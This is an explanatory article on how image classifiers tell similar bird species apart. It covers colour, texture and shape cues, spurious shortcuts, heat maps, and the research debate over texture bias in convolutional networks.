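# Colour and texture shortcuts in image classifiers: how models tell similar species apart, and when the cue is spurious

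## Colour, texture and shape as evidence of species

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as the name of a species. Fine-grained classification is a harder version of this task, in which the labels stand for things that look much alike, such as different species of sparrow. A photograph of a bird contains many cues, meaning visible properties that carry information about the label. These include the colour of the plumage, its texture (the repeated fine pattern of a surface, such as barring on feathers), the shape of the bill, and the reeds or snow behind the bird.

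Some of these cues are traits of the species, while others only happened to accompany its name in the training photographs. A high accuracy score does not show which kind a classifier uses. Researchers have tried to distinguish them by testing classifiers on images with conflicting cues, images with a cue removed, edited photographs, and photographs from new conditions. They have also edited models' internal features and used explanations based on prototypes (stored examples of image parts) and heat maps of the regions that mattered to a prediction.

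### How a classifier learns from labelled photographs

A classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns the pixel values of a photograph into one score per species, and the species with the highest score is its prediction. During training, a computer runs the function on labelled photographs, measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The label is the only guidance, and it does not indicate which features of the bird identify its species. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, point out that a model can therefore learn any rule that matches the photographs to their labels.

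Convolutional neural networks slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of blue, wherever it occurs, and its responses form a coarse picture called a feature map. The next layer runs its filters over those maps, so later layers respond to larger and more complex patterns. The last layer converts the result into scores.

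A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. In a step called self-attention, every patch exchanges information with every other patch. The model can therefore combine a bird's bill at one edge of the picture with its tail at the other from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network usually needs several layers to connect them.

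Few people train either kind of network from scratch for a task with a few thousand photographs. He, Mulqueeney and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Applying AI to Evolutionary Morphology*, describe the usual alternative, which is to take a network that has already learned general visual features from a large collection and retrain all of it, or only its final layers, on the new task. Image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers, suit this approach well. One example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Its training made the numbers for a picture similar to those for its own caption and different from those for other captions. A researcher can leave such an encoder unchanged and fit a simple classifier on top, often just a weighted sum of the numbers for each species. A cue then affects the answer only if the encoder preserves it and the classifier gives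 it weight.

### Two collections of bird photographs

Much of the work on birds uses CUB-200-2011 (CUB). For *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 species by searching Flickr, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to remove the wrong ones. The workers also drew a box around each bird, marked the positions of 15 body parts, and answered 28 questions about its appearance. Those answers yield 312 yes-or-no attributes, most of them about the colour, pattern or shape of one part (belly colour alone has 15 options). CUB is convenient for studying cues because a researcher can find the bill in each photograph where it is visible and look up what people said about its colour.

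For *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015) asked experts to check all of CUB. The experts found 494 errors, which the paper puts at about 4.4% of the photographs. Errors at that rate in the training labels raised the test error by only about one percentage point. The filtering of the photographs may matter more here. In a sample of 40 species, Mechanical Turk workers had thrown out an average of 11.6% of the correct photographs, and these tended to be the difficult ones. The test photographs went through the same filter as the training photographs, so a rule that works only on clear and typical birds loses little accuracy on the official test. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, also warns that networks pretrained on other Flickr pictures may already have been trained on some of the test images.

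Van Horn and colleagues built NABirds, a dataset of 48,562 photographs of North American birds, curated by ornithologists and sorted into 555 categories. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology's *NABirds Dataset* page lists 400 species. There are more categories than species because the experts split a species into separate "visual categories" where sex, age or plumage changes a bird's appearance. For example, they split two species of hawk into six categories. The CUB dataset has one label per species, so a blue male Indigo Bunting and a brown female get the same label.

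### The Indigo Bunting and the Blue Grosbeak

These two North American songbirds belong to the same genus, and the breeding males of both are blue. Tao and Shokri chose them as the most similar pair they could find in CUB. For each species they took the most likely attributes from the annotations, and the two lists were identical. They found the difference on a birdwatching website, which describes the grosbeak's bill as bigger and heavier.

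They then trained ten small networks on the same 60 photographs of the two birds, using only the labels. On average, two of these networks gave the same answer on 58.4% of the test photographs, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the training also used masks that marked the bill, agreement rose to 87.0%. The networks had only two convolutional layers, and a large pretrained model would very likely do better. Still, the result is a fair illustration of how loosely a small set of labels constrains the rule a network learns when the species differ in one small part.

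Tao and Shokri overstate the similarity between blue grosbeaks and indigo buntings when they describe them as visually identical apart from the bill. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology's *Indigo Bunting Similar Species Comparison* lists three differences for breeding males: the grosbeak is larger, its bill is thicker, and it has rusty wingbars that the bunting lacks. The wingbars are probably missing from Tao and Shokri's description because a list of most likely attributes keeps only the most common answers. Body size does not help a classifier much if the researcher crops each photograph to the bird and rescales it, as Tao and Shokri did. The wingbars do help, but not in every photograph. Female and immature grosbeaks are brown with brown wingbars, according to the lab's *Blue Grosbeak Similar Species Comparison*, and *Blue Grosbeak and Indigo Bunting*, an identification article for birders,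 has a photograph of a bunting in fresh plumage whose cinnamon-brown feather edges suggest two wingbars. Male buntings are also not blue all over throughout the year. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology's *Indigo Bunting Photo Gallery* includes a nonbreeding male blotched with brown and draws attention to the bill, which is still smaller than a grosbeak's.

A diagnostic trait is a property of the organism that separates it from similar species wherever and whenever someone photographs it. The bill nearly meets this standard for the bunting and the grosbeak. The wingbars meet it for part of the population, and blue plumage doesn't meet it.

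One can put a number on how well a cue separates two species within a given collection. Berg and Belhumeur, in *How Do You Tell a Blackbird from a Crow?* (2013), wanted to generate a field guide automatically, and ranked candidate features of each pair of species by

$$d = \frac{(\mu_2 - \mu_1)^2}{\sigma_1 \sigma_2}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average values of the feature in the two species and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are its standard deviations. A feature scores well if the averages lie far apart and the individuals of each species vary little. If both species come in brown and in black, body colour scores badly, as it should. But all four quantities come from the photographs at hand. A colour that separates two species perfectly in a set of summer photographs gets a high $d$, whatever happens to it in winter.

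### Spurious cues and shortcuts

A spurious cue correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably in the conditions where the model is used. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious cue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularise the term "shortcut", applying it to a wide range of odd failures. One network recognised cows well on grass but poorly elsewhere. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

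In their own deliberately simple demonstration, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position rather than shape.

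At least three rules fit the training pictures here: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also pass the standard machine-learning test, which uses new pictures drawn in the same way as the training pictures, so that test can't reveal which rule the network has learned. Finding out requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses images from conditions that differ from the training data. For example, a rule that counts pixels fails when the size of the shapes is randomised.

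The star-and-moon network learned to use position partly because, according to Geirhos and colleagues, this kind of training picks up any feature sufficient to separate the classes, and the usual error measure encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple one. Which features are simple also depends on the architecture. The star-and-moon network connected every pixel to every unit of its first layer. A convolutional network could not have used position in this way, because its filters respond in the same way at every position.

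Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as "intended" depends on the observer. That is true enough for stars and moons, but the question is easier to settle for species, because biologists can check living birds and museum specimens to see whether a trait holds across seasons, sexes and regions, without using a classifier.

### A red bird and a brown bird

The following example is invented to show the arithmetic. Half of the training photographs show species A, which is red in 90% of them and brown in the rest. The other half show species B, which is always brown. The two species have different bills all year round, but leaves or the bird's posture hide the bill in 16% of the photographs.

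Labelling red birds A and brown birds B gives the right answer for 90% of the A photographs and all of the B photographs, or 95% overall. Using the bill instead gives the right answer in the 84% of photographs where it is visible and, by guessing, in half of the other 16%, or 92% overall. Training based on accuracy will therefore favour the colour rule, which will also score higher on new photographs of the same kind.

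In winter, only 20% of the A birds are red. The colour rule still gets every B right but only a fifth of the A photographs, so its accuracy drops to 60%, while the bill rule stays at 92%. The colour rule also misidentified every brown A in training, but brown A birds made up only 5% of the training photographs, so these errors barely lowered its average accuracy.

Colour is still useful to a model. Suppose a mixed rule classifies any red bird as A, uses the bill to classify brown birds, and defaults to B when a brown bird's bill is hidden. If bills are hidden equally often in red and brown birds, this rule scores 99.2% on the training photographs and 93.6% in winter, better than the bill rule in both seasons. Red is good evidence for A all year, but the inference from brown to B fails.

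| Rule | Training photographs | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 95% | 60% |
| Bill only | 92% | 92% |
| Red first, then bill | 99.2% | 93.6% |

### Two causal questions

People who ask whether a classifier uses "causal features" may be asking whether the cue causes the model's answer. They may instead be asking about the birds, and whether belonging to the species produces the trait in a stable way.

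*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses the old example of storks and births to distinguish correlation from causation. The number of storks may help to predict the birth rate, but a government that bred storks would not get more babies. To find out what causes what, one has to consider an intervention, which means setting one variable to a chosen value and seeing what follows.

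For the model, the intervention is a change to the image. Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for some species on photograph $x$, and let $x_{c \leftarrow v}$ be the same photograph with cue $c$ set to the value $v$ and everything else left alone. The model's reliance on the cue, for that photograph, is

$$R_c(x) = f(x_{c \leftarrow v}) - f(x)$$

and an average over many photographs gives the reliance of the model as a whole. One can equally measure the change in accuracy. "Everything else left alone" is the difficult part in practice, since painting a red bird brown can easily alter the contrast of its feather pattern too.

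Reliance on one cue can also be hard to detect when a second cue gives the same answer. Under the mixed rule above, repainting a red A bird brown changes the answer only in the 16% of photographs where the bill is hidden. In the rest, the rule still gets the same answer from the bill. A researcher who tested only a few clear portraits would wrongly conclude that the rule doesn't use colour.

An Indigo Bunting's species, through its genes and development, produces its plumage, and the plumage produces the pattern of light in the photograph. A classifier that identifies species from photographs therefore predicts a cause from its effect, which Schölkopf and colleagues call anticausal prediction. Their example is a handwritten digit, where the intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, hold that most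 machine-learning tasks have this form. Because plumage is an effect of species rather than its cause, a "causal feature" for species cannot mean a feature that causes the label.

A bird's label can mean either its species or the name an annotator gave it. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021), a paper on language data, treats a human annotation as an effect of the input, because the annotator writes it after seeing the input. The same holds for a name that a Mechanical Turk worker approved. If someone repaints the bird in a photograph, the worker may well choose another name, but the bird's species stays the same. The errors in CUB are cases where the approved name and the species differ.

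Prediction from effect to cause has a known weakness, and Bayes' rule shows where it lies:

$$P(\text{species} \mid \text{cue}) = \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{species})\, P(\text{species})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

Schölkopf and colleagues argue that when the mix of species changes, the mechanism, here the chance of a cue given the species, should stay the same, but the chance of the species given the cue, which a classifier estimates, will not. In the invented case, a brown bird in the training photographs is a B with probability 0.5/0.55, or 91%. At a site where A made up nine tenths of the birds and each species' plumage was unchanged, that probability would fall to 53%.

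Winter causes a worse problem, because plumage depends on season as well as species. The chance that a bird of species A is red falls from 90% to 20%, and with equal numbers of both species, a brown bird is a B 56% of the time. A trait is diagnostic if its distribution differs clearly between the species and, within each species, stays the same across seasons, places, ages and sexes. In the invented case, bill shape meets both conditions. Colour separates the species quite well in the training set, but it isn't diagnostic because it changes with the season.

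The invented rules show that a model can rely on a cue or ignore it, whether or not the cue is diagnostic. A model with the colour rule relies on colour, which is not diagnostic, and ignores the bill, which is. A model with the bill rule relies on the bill and ignores colour. Reliance and diagnostic value therefore need separate evidence. Repainting photographs would show that the colour-rule model relies heavily on colour, but not whether colour is diagnostic. The experiment involves only the model and the pictures, so the result would be the same if A birds stayed red all winter. Years of fieldwork could establish that the bill separates the species without revealing whether any particular network uses it.

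### What a heat map shows

A popular way to inspect a classifier is to colour in the regions of the photograph that contributed most to its answer. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced one of the standard methods. It works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the response of filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$ of the grid, and $y^c$ for the model's score for class $c$. The method first computes how much the score would change with a small change in each response, and averages this over all $Z$ positions to get one weight per filter:

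$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative values to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right)$$

The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the original experiments, which software stretches over the photograph.

Summing over $k$ discards information about the kind of cue. One filter may respond to blue and another to a curved edge, but the map holds only their weighted total at each position. A bright patch on a grosbeak's head could therefore mean that the network relied on the colour of the face, the outline of the bill, or the texture of the feathers around it. *Grad-CAM* acknowledges a similar limitation. For a picture that the network labelled "tiger cat", the map easily locates the cat but leaves it unclear why the network chose that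 particular kind of cat. Multiplying the map by the output of a pixel-level method gives a sharper variant that picks out the stripes, ears and eyes.

The map is only an approximate guide, even to which parts of the image affect the score. *Grad-CAM* compared it with a direct test that masked one patch of the image after another and recorded the change in the score. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is weak, though higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 for the three other methods tested. Masking does measure the effect of changing the image, but it can't separate the cues within a patch. Masking the grosbeak's bill, for example, removes its size, colour and outline together.

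## The cat with elephant skin: do classifiers rely on texture, colour or shape?

Researchers can keep the whole object in view and change one kind of cue across the picture, instead of masking a patch of it. The best-known experiment that does this includes a picture of a cat covered in elephant skin. People call such a picture a cat, but ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gave "Indian elephant" a score of 64%.

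### Shape against texture

For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures like this one. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bird, bottle and truck. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, such as a close-up of fur or a mass of bottles. A style-transfer program then combined the two sets in pairs. It adjusts a picture until a network's responses to it match the photograph's in layout and the texture's in overall statistics, so the result has roughly the outlines of the object and the surface of the texture. In this cue-conflict test, the two cues indicate different classes, and the classifier's answer shows which one it followed.

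Four convolutional networks took the test. All had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the team grouped their 1,000 possible answers into the 16 broad ones. Ten people saw the same pictures for a fraction of a second each and clicked on one of 16 icons. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

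The people had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%, so all four networks followed texture more often than shape. The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, and according to a footnote in the paper, a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

In earlier tests with simpler pictures, the networks recognised greyscale objects about as well as coloured ones, but did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks may have needed texture, or they may just never have seen a line drawing. Style transfer avoided this problem because its pictures look more like photographs.

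To test whether the architecture was responsible, Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture almost useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. The architecture can therefore learn shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet does little to encourage this. A network limited to windows of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about their arrangement, still had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. On the stylised version, a network with the same restriction did so for 10%.

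The paper suggests that ordinary networks may be taking a "shortcut" by using texture. The experiment doesn't establish this if a shortcut means a rule that rests on a spurious cue. Elephants have elephant skin in every season and every country, and it separates them from cats as well as their outline does. The test measures which cue a model follows, but no real cat has elephant skin. Texture may still be a fragile cue, because noise, rain or snow can obscure it. The network trained on stylised pictures performed better under almost all the distortions the team tried, with blur as the exception.

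### How training moves the score

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the part of training that produces texture bias, and tested random cropping as one possible cause. Standard ImageNet training shows the network a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, enlarged to full size. Such a small piece may contain plenty of fur but none of the animal's outline. When they used central crops instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

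They also altered the training photographs with colour distortion, blur and noise. The effects added up, and combined with larger crops and longer training, they brought the shape bias to 62.2%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. That fall suggests shape is not simply the better cue for this task. Replacing convolution with self-attention made little difference, with a shape bias of 20.2% against 23.2% for a matching convolutional network.

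A network with a low shape bias can still contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted simple classifiers to their internal activations. Using activations from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a classifier correctly identified the shape in cue-conflict pictures 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. AlexNet's later layers discarded part of the shape information. A new species classifier placed on top of a frozen network may therefore give weight to a cue that the original classifier neglected.

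Their paper raises the hypothesis that texture bias comes partly from fine-grained labels, because ImageNet includes many breeds of dog and a network may need texture to tell similarly shaped breeds apart. They tested this with networks that learned their features without labels. Among the ResNet-50s, the highest shape bias was 37.0%, for a method called SimCLR, compared with 21.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on labels. But a labelled network reached 40.4% when it received the same altered photographs as SimCLR, so the alterations seem to matter more than the labels. The comparison isn't a clean test of the hypothesis, though, because the team trained the final layers of every network on ImageNet's labels before measuring the bias.

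### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original conclusion. They have three objections to the cue-conflict pictures and procedure:

- The "texture" in the pictures includes colour and pieces of shape. In a picture of a boat with the texture of chairs, parts of chairs remain visible.
- Style transfer also covers the background with the texture, while the shape occupies only part of the picture. A convolutional network adds up evidence from all positions, so texture starts with an advantage.
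- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

More generally, they object that a cue can win a conflict because it is conspicuous, even if the network would do well without it on a normal photograph. They argue that one should measure dependence with a suppression test, which weakens a cue and records how much accuracy the model loses.

They used a different operation to suppress each cue. For shape, they cut the picture into a grid of square tiles and shuffled them. A three-by-three grid breaks up the object's outline but keeps large parts of it together, while a six-by-six grid also breaks up many of the parts. They call the information lost in these two cases global and local shape, respectively. For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, weighted towards those of similar colour.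 This blurs faint, fine patterns but mostly preserves strong edges. For colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories. Each person saw only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second, and chose from a list of words rather than icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered versions as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

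| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3, a small network for phones | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ConvNeXt V2, a recent convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
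| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training, which is closest to the networks in the original study, lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture or colour. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. The same architecture did much better with modern training, so this weakness isn't built into it. CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions, came closest to people.

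The percentages in different columns are hard to compare because the operations removed different amounts of each cue. The team measured how much texture and edge structure survived, on scales where the untouched picture scores 1. Pictures put through the bilateral filter scored 0.52 for texture and 0.80 for edge structure, while those shuffled on the six-by-six grid scored only 0.18 for edge structure. The 20% loss in the texture column therefore resulted from roughly halving texture, while the 72% loss in the local-shape column resulted from removing more than four fifths of the edge structure. A stronger texture filter might well have produced a larger drop. The two scales also measure different things, so the amounts removed can't be matched exactly.

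Shuffling also draws a grid of artificial edges across the picture. In a control experiment, the team pasted only these edges onto unshuffled photographs. With an eight-by-eight grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the edges alone and 7% with real shuffling. ConvNeXt V2 kept 91% with the edges alone and 35% with real shuffling. The edges don't explain the whole effect, as the team says, but they explain a good deal of it for ResNet-50.

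Burgert and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They write that shape, texture and colour depend on one another, that their operations reduce cues without eliminating them, and that filtering and shuffling can introduce artefacts. They also note that some modern training methods resemble the test. A network trained on pictures with missing pieces may handle shuffled tiles better for that reason alone, which makes the two ResNet-50s harder to compare.

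### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

The pattern in the table doesn't hold for every kind of picture. The same team trained ResNet-50 on five collections each of ordinary photographs, medical images and pictures of the Earth from above. The number of classes differed, so they corrected for guessing:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

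On ordinary photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy the most. Most of the medical networks lost a lot of accuracy in greyscale, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions. The exception was on a set of chest X-rays, which were already greyscale. The networks for aerial and satellite images relied on texture more than the others did, and also on colour. From above, fields and residential areas look like repeated patterns and have no typical outline.

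When a ResNet-50 had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories, it kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with the texture filter and 24% with shuffling. The texture-filter figure was about 80% in the 16-category experiment. The photographs in that smaller experiment were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, so part of the gap probably comes from the choice of pictures, but a gap is also what one would expect if finer distinctions need finer detail. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the 1,000 categories, but reliance on texture was unusually high in some, including the Chesapeake Bay retriever, the sidewinder rattlesnake, the American alligator and the bolete, a mushroom. Several of these are the sort of category that a species classifier has to handle.

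### What a ratio conceals

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agree that the original pictures are unsatisfactory. They also object that the formula doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. Suppose that one network names the shape correctly in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2%, while another manages 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the second recognises each cue ten times as often.

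A rise in shape bias can therefore mean that a network got worse at recognising texture without getting better at recognising shape. Something like this seems to happen in adversarial training, which exposes a network to small pixel changes computed to mislead it. In one ResNet-50 that Kim and colleagues tested, strong adversarial training raised the shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures from 22% to 74%. But it scored only 0.43 on their own measure of how well a network recognises shape, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.56.

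They also object to grouping or filtering a network's answers. If its first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test that permits only "cat" and "dog" will record "cat". Across the convolutional networks they tested, the first choice among all the ImageNet labels matched the shape in only 4% of the cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21%, so it usually matched neither.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has separate pictures for each cue. A shape picture shows the contours of an object as white lines on black. A texture picture is made of patches cut from inside an object and rearranged so that no outline remains. The set has 6,000 pictures in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as the hourglass, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as brain coral and the cheetah, have a distinctive texture.

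The score uses the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all labels. If $r_i$ is that position for picture $i$, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

First place counts 1, second place one half, and hundredth place 0.01. Shape sensitivity and texture sensitivity are calculated separately, so a network can do well or badly on both. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

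People found the new pictures much clearer. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means that everyone gives the same answer and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.98 for the new shape pictures and 0.80 for the new texture pictures, compared with 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture in the old cue-conflict pictures. When asked to name both cues in the old pictures, people were right about the shape 78% of the time and about the texture 42% of the time. The human shape bias of 95.9% may therefore be partly due to people not being able to tell what the texture was.

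An ordinary ResNet-50 was about equally sensitive to shape (0.56) and texture (0.57). Adding stylised pictures to its training raised shape sensitivity to 0.73 and lowered texture sensitivity to 0.51, so the effect that Geirhos and colleagues reported for this kind of training also appears on a different test. Modern training recipes that mix or partly erase pictures mostly raised both sensitivities. Among ResNet-50s with different training, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both cues, which suggests that the better models use both.

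Kim and colleagues also criticise the suppression tests, writing that Burgert and colleagues do not fully account for low-level texture and still rely on a ratio. The first criticism is consistent with the figures for the bilateral filter, which left about half of the texture in place. The second is less convincing, because the table above reports a separate loss for each cue, so a higher value for shape does not require a lower one for texture.

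The experimental evidence for preferring REFINED-BIAS to the suppression tests is hard to assess. Both benchmarks were applied to networks trained with several methods that were expected to increase a preference for shape. REFINED-BIAS showed an increase for all of the methods, and the suppression tests did not. This supports REFINED-BIAS if the expectation was right, but whether a training method makes a network prefer shape is one of the things such a benchmark is supposed to find out.

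REFINED-BIAS also can't show which cue a network would use for a category with both shape and texture cues, because it measures shape on hourglasses and texture on corals. When the team tried categories without a dominant cue, the results became mixed and mostly lost statistical significance. The team treats this as a reason to pick distinctive categories, but similar species seldom have one dominant cue.

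Part of the original finding still holds. Standard networks trained on ImageNet do tend to follow texture in style-transfer pictures, and training can change this a great deal. But it no longer follows that they depend mainly on texture when classifying normal photographs. Although the two newer methods measure this dependence differently, neither finds it to be strong in an ordinary ResNet-50. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "texture". The first study counts a fragment of a chair as texture, because many chairs side by side form a repeated pattern, while the second counts it as local shape. Barring on a feather could likewise count as either, depending on how large the bird is in the frame.

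### Why a network may learn colour first

Networks trained on ImageNet may rely on texture because it predicts the label well or because it is easy to learn. Separating these explanations requires a dataset in which different cues predict the label equally well. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built one from simple coloured figures on a black background.

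In the training pictures, colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together. In a simplified version, label 1 might be a small white square, label 2 a medium red ellipse and label 3 a large blue triangle. A network could then get a perfect score on the training pictures using any one of these cues. The team then tested the networks on all the other combinations. A network that relies on size gives a small blue triangle label 1, while one that relies on colour or shape gives it label 3. A small blue ellipse separates all three cues, because it gets label 1 by size, label 2 by shape and label 3 by colour.

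They trained three kinds of network, including a convolutional network and a vision transformer, ten times each from different random starting points. In every run, the network relied mainly on colour, with accuracy near 100% when colour determined the correct answer. For two of the three architectures, accuracy on the other cues was about a third, which is what a network would score by ignoring them. The convolutional network also made slight use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When they made colour uninformative, the networks relied on size instead.

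Scimeca and colleagues explain this by the complexity of each cue, meaning the length of the shortest description that captures it. They argue that far more settings of a network's parameters produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. They also found that the error stayed low over a wider region around solutions based on colour than around those based on orientation, so a small change to the parameters does little harm to a colour solution.

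The implication for birds is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Colour is about as easy to use as it can be when a figure is pure red on black. Plumage changes with the light, the angle and the camera, and the same blue may appear in the sky behind the bird. In the same paper, networks trained on photographs of faces had a much weaker order of preference among the labelled cues, which were ethnicity, gender and age. Ethnicity came first, but none of the three accounted for all of the networks' accuracy, and the team suspects that the networks also used an unlabelled cue.

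If a network learns colour first, that can keep it from learning a better cue such as the bill, because training changes the network little once a simple rule makes no errors. A few photographs that break the rule, such as those of brown individuals of a mostly red species, would help if training gave enough weight to errors on them.

### Birds, flowers and pets without their colours

Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, trained networks on normally coloured photographs from several datasets, including CUB, the Oxford collection of flowers and the Oxford-IIIT collection of cat and dog breeds. They then tested the networks on images in normal colour, greyscale and wrong colours. To make the wrong colours, they put the green values into the red channel, the blue values into the green channel and the red values into the blue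 channel. This turns a red bird blue and a blue bird green, but leaves the edges roughly where they were.

Accuracy was highest on images in normal colours, lower in greyscale and lowest in the wrong colours. This order held for networks trained from scratch and for networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the new dataset. It also held across four convolutional architectures trained from scratch. Singh and colleagues conclude that the dependence on colour has more to do with the dataset than with the architecture.

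The network did worse on wrongly coloured pictures than on greyscale ones. If colour were only a helpful extra, it should have done about equally well on both, so the false colour apparently pushed it towards the wrong label. Part of the extra drop in performance could also be because the wrongly coloured pictures differ more from the training pictures in their overall statistics than the greyscale ones do.

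Networks trained from scratch were much less accurate in greyscale on the birds than on the pets. Colour may matter more for telling bird species apart than for telling breeds of cat and dog apart, but the paper notes that CUB also has more classes, 200 compared with 37 in the pet collection. With more classes, there are more wrong answers close to the right one, so any loss of information will reduce accuracy more.

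Pretraining on ImageNet made the networks less dependent on colour. Random colour changes during training reduced the dependence further but did not improve accuracy on normal photographs. In Burgert and colleagues' suppression tests on flowers and pets, pretrained networks likewise lost only a little accuracy in greyscale, while networks trained from scratch lost more. The flower network trained from scratch also stayed comparatively accurate after heavy shuffling of the image tiles, presumably because a small tile still shows a petal's colour and surface.

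These two papers do not settle much about birds, because neither the suppression tests nor REFINED-BIAS included a dataset of bird species. The evidence on birds comes from CUB alone, with convolutional networks of a kind already standard in 2020. The greyscale test removes the colour of the leaves, water and sky as well as the plumage, so a network that recognised a species by green reeds would lose accuracy too. To separate the two cues, researchers would have to recolour the bird and leave its surroundings unchanged.

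Converting images to greyscale also removes colour differences unevenly. The usual conversion, which Singh and colleagues used, is a weighted sum of the three channels, with weights of about 0.29 for red, 0.59 for green and 0.11 for blue. Two plumages of different hue can come out as the same grey. A yellow bird and a dark blue one remain easy to tell apart, because yellow becomes light grey and dark blue becomes dark grey.

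### What averages say about similar species

The cue-conflict and suppression experiments use 16 categories, only one of which is for birds, so a network that mistakes one songbird for another is still scored as correct. The basic ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy in greyscale, but that figure only measures how well it separates broad categories such as birds, trucks, bottles and cats. It would be the same even if the network could no longer tell apart any two bird species that differ in colour.

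Testing on a full set of species is better, but average accuracy can still hide how much a network depends on colour for a few of them. Suppose a network recognises 200 species perfectly. Twenty of these form ten pairs whose members differ only in colour, while the other 180 species differ in shape as well. In greyscale, the network has to guess between the two members of each pair, so it gets half of those photographs right and its overall accuracy falls from 100% to 95%. From that number alone, a reader would conclude that the network hardly uses colour, although it needs colour to identify one species in ten.

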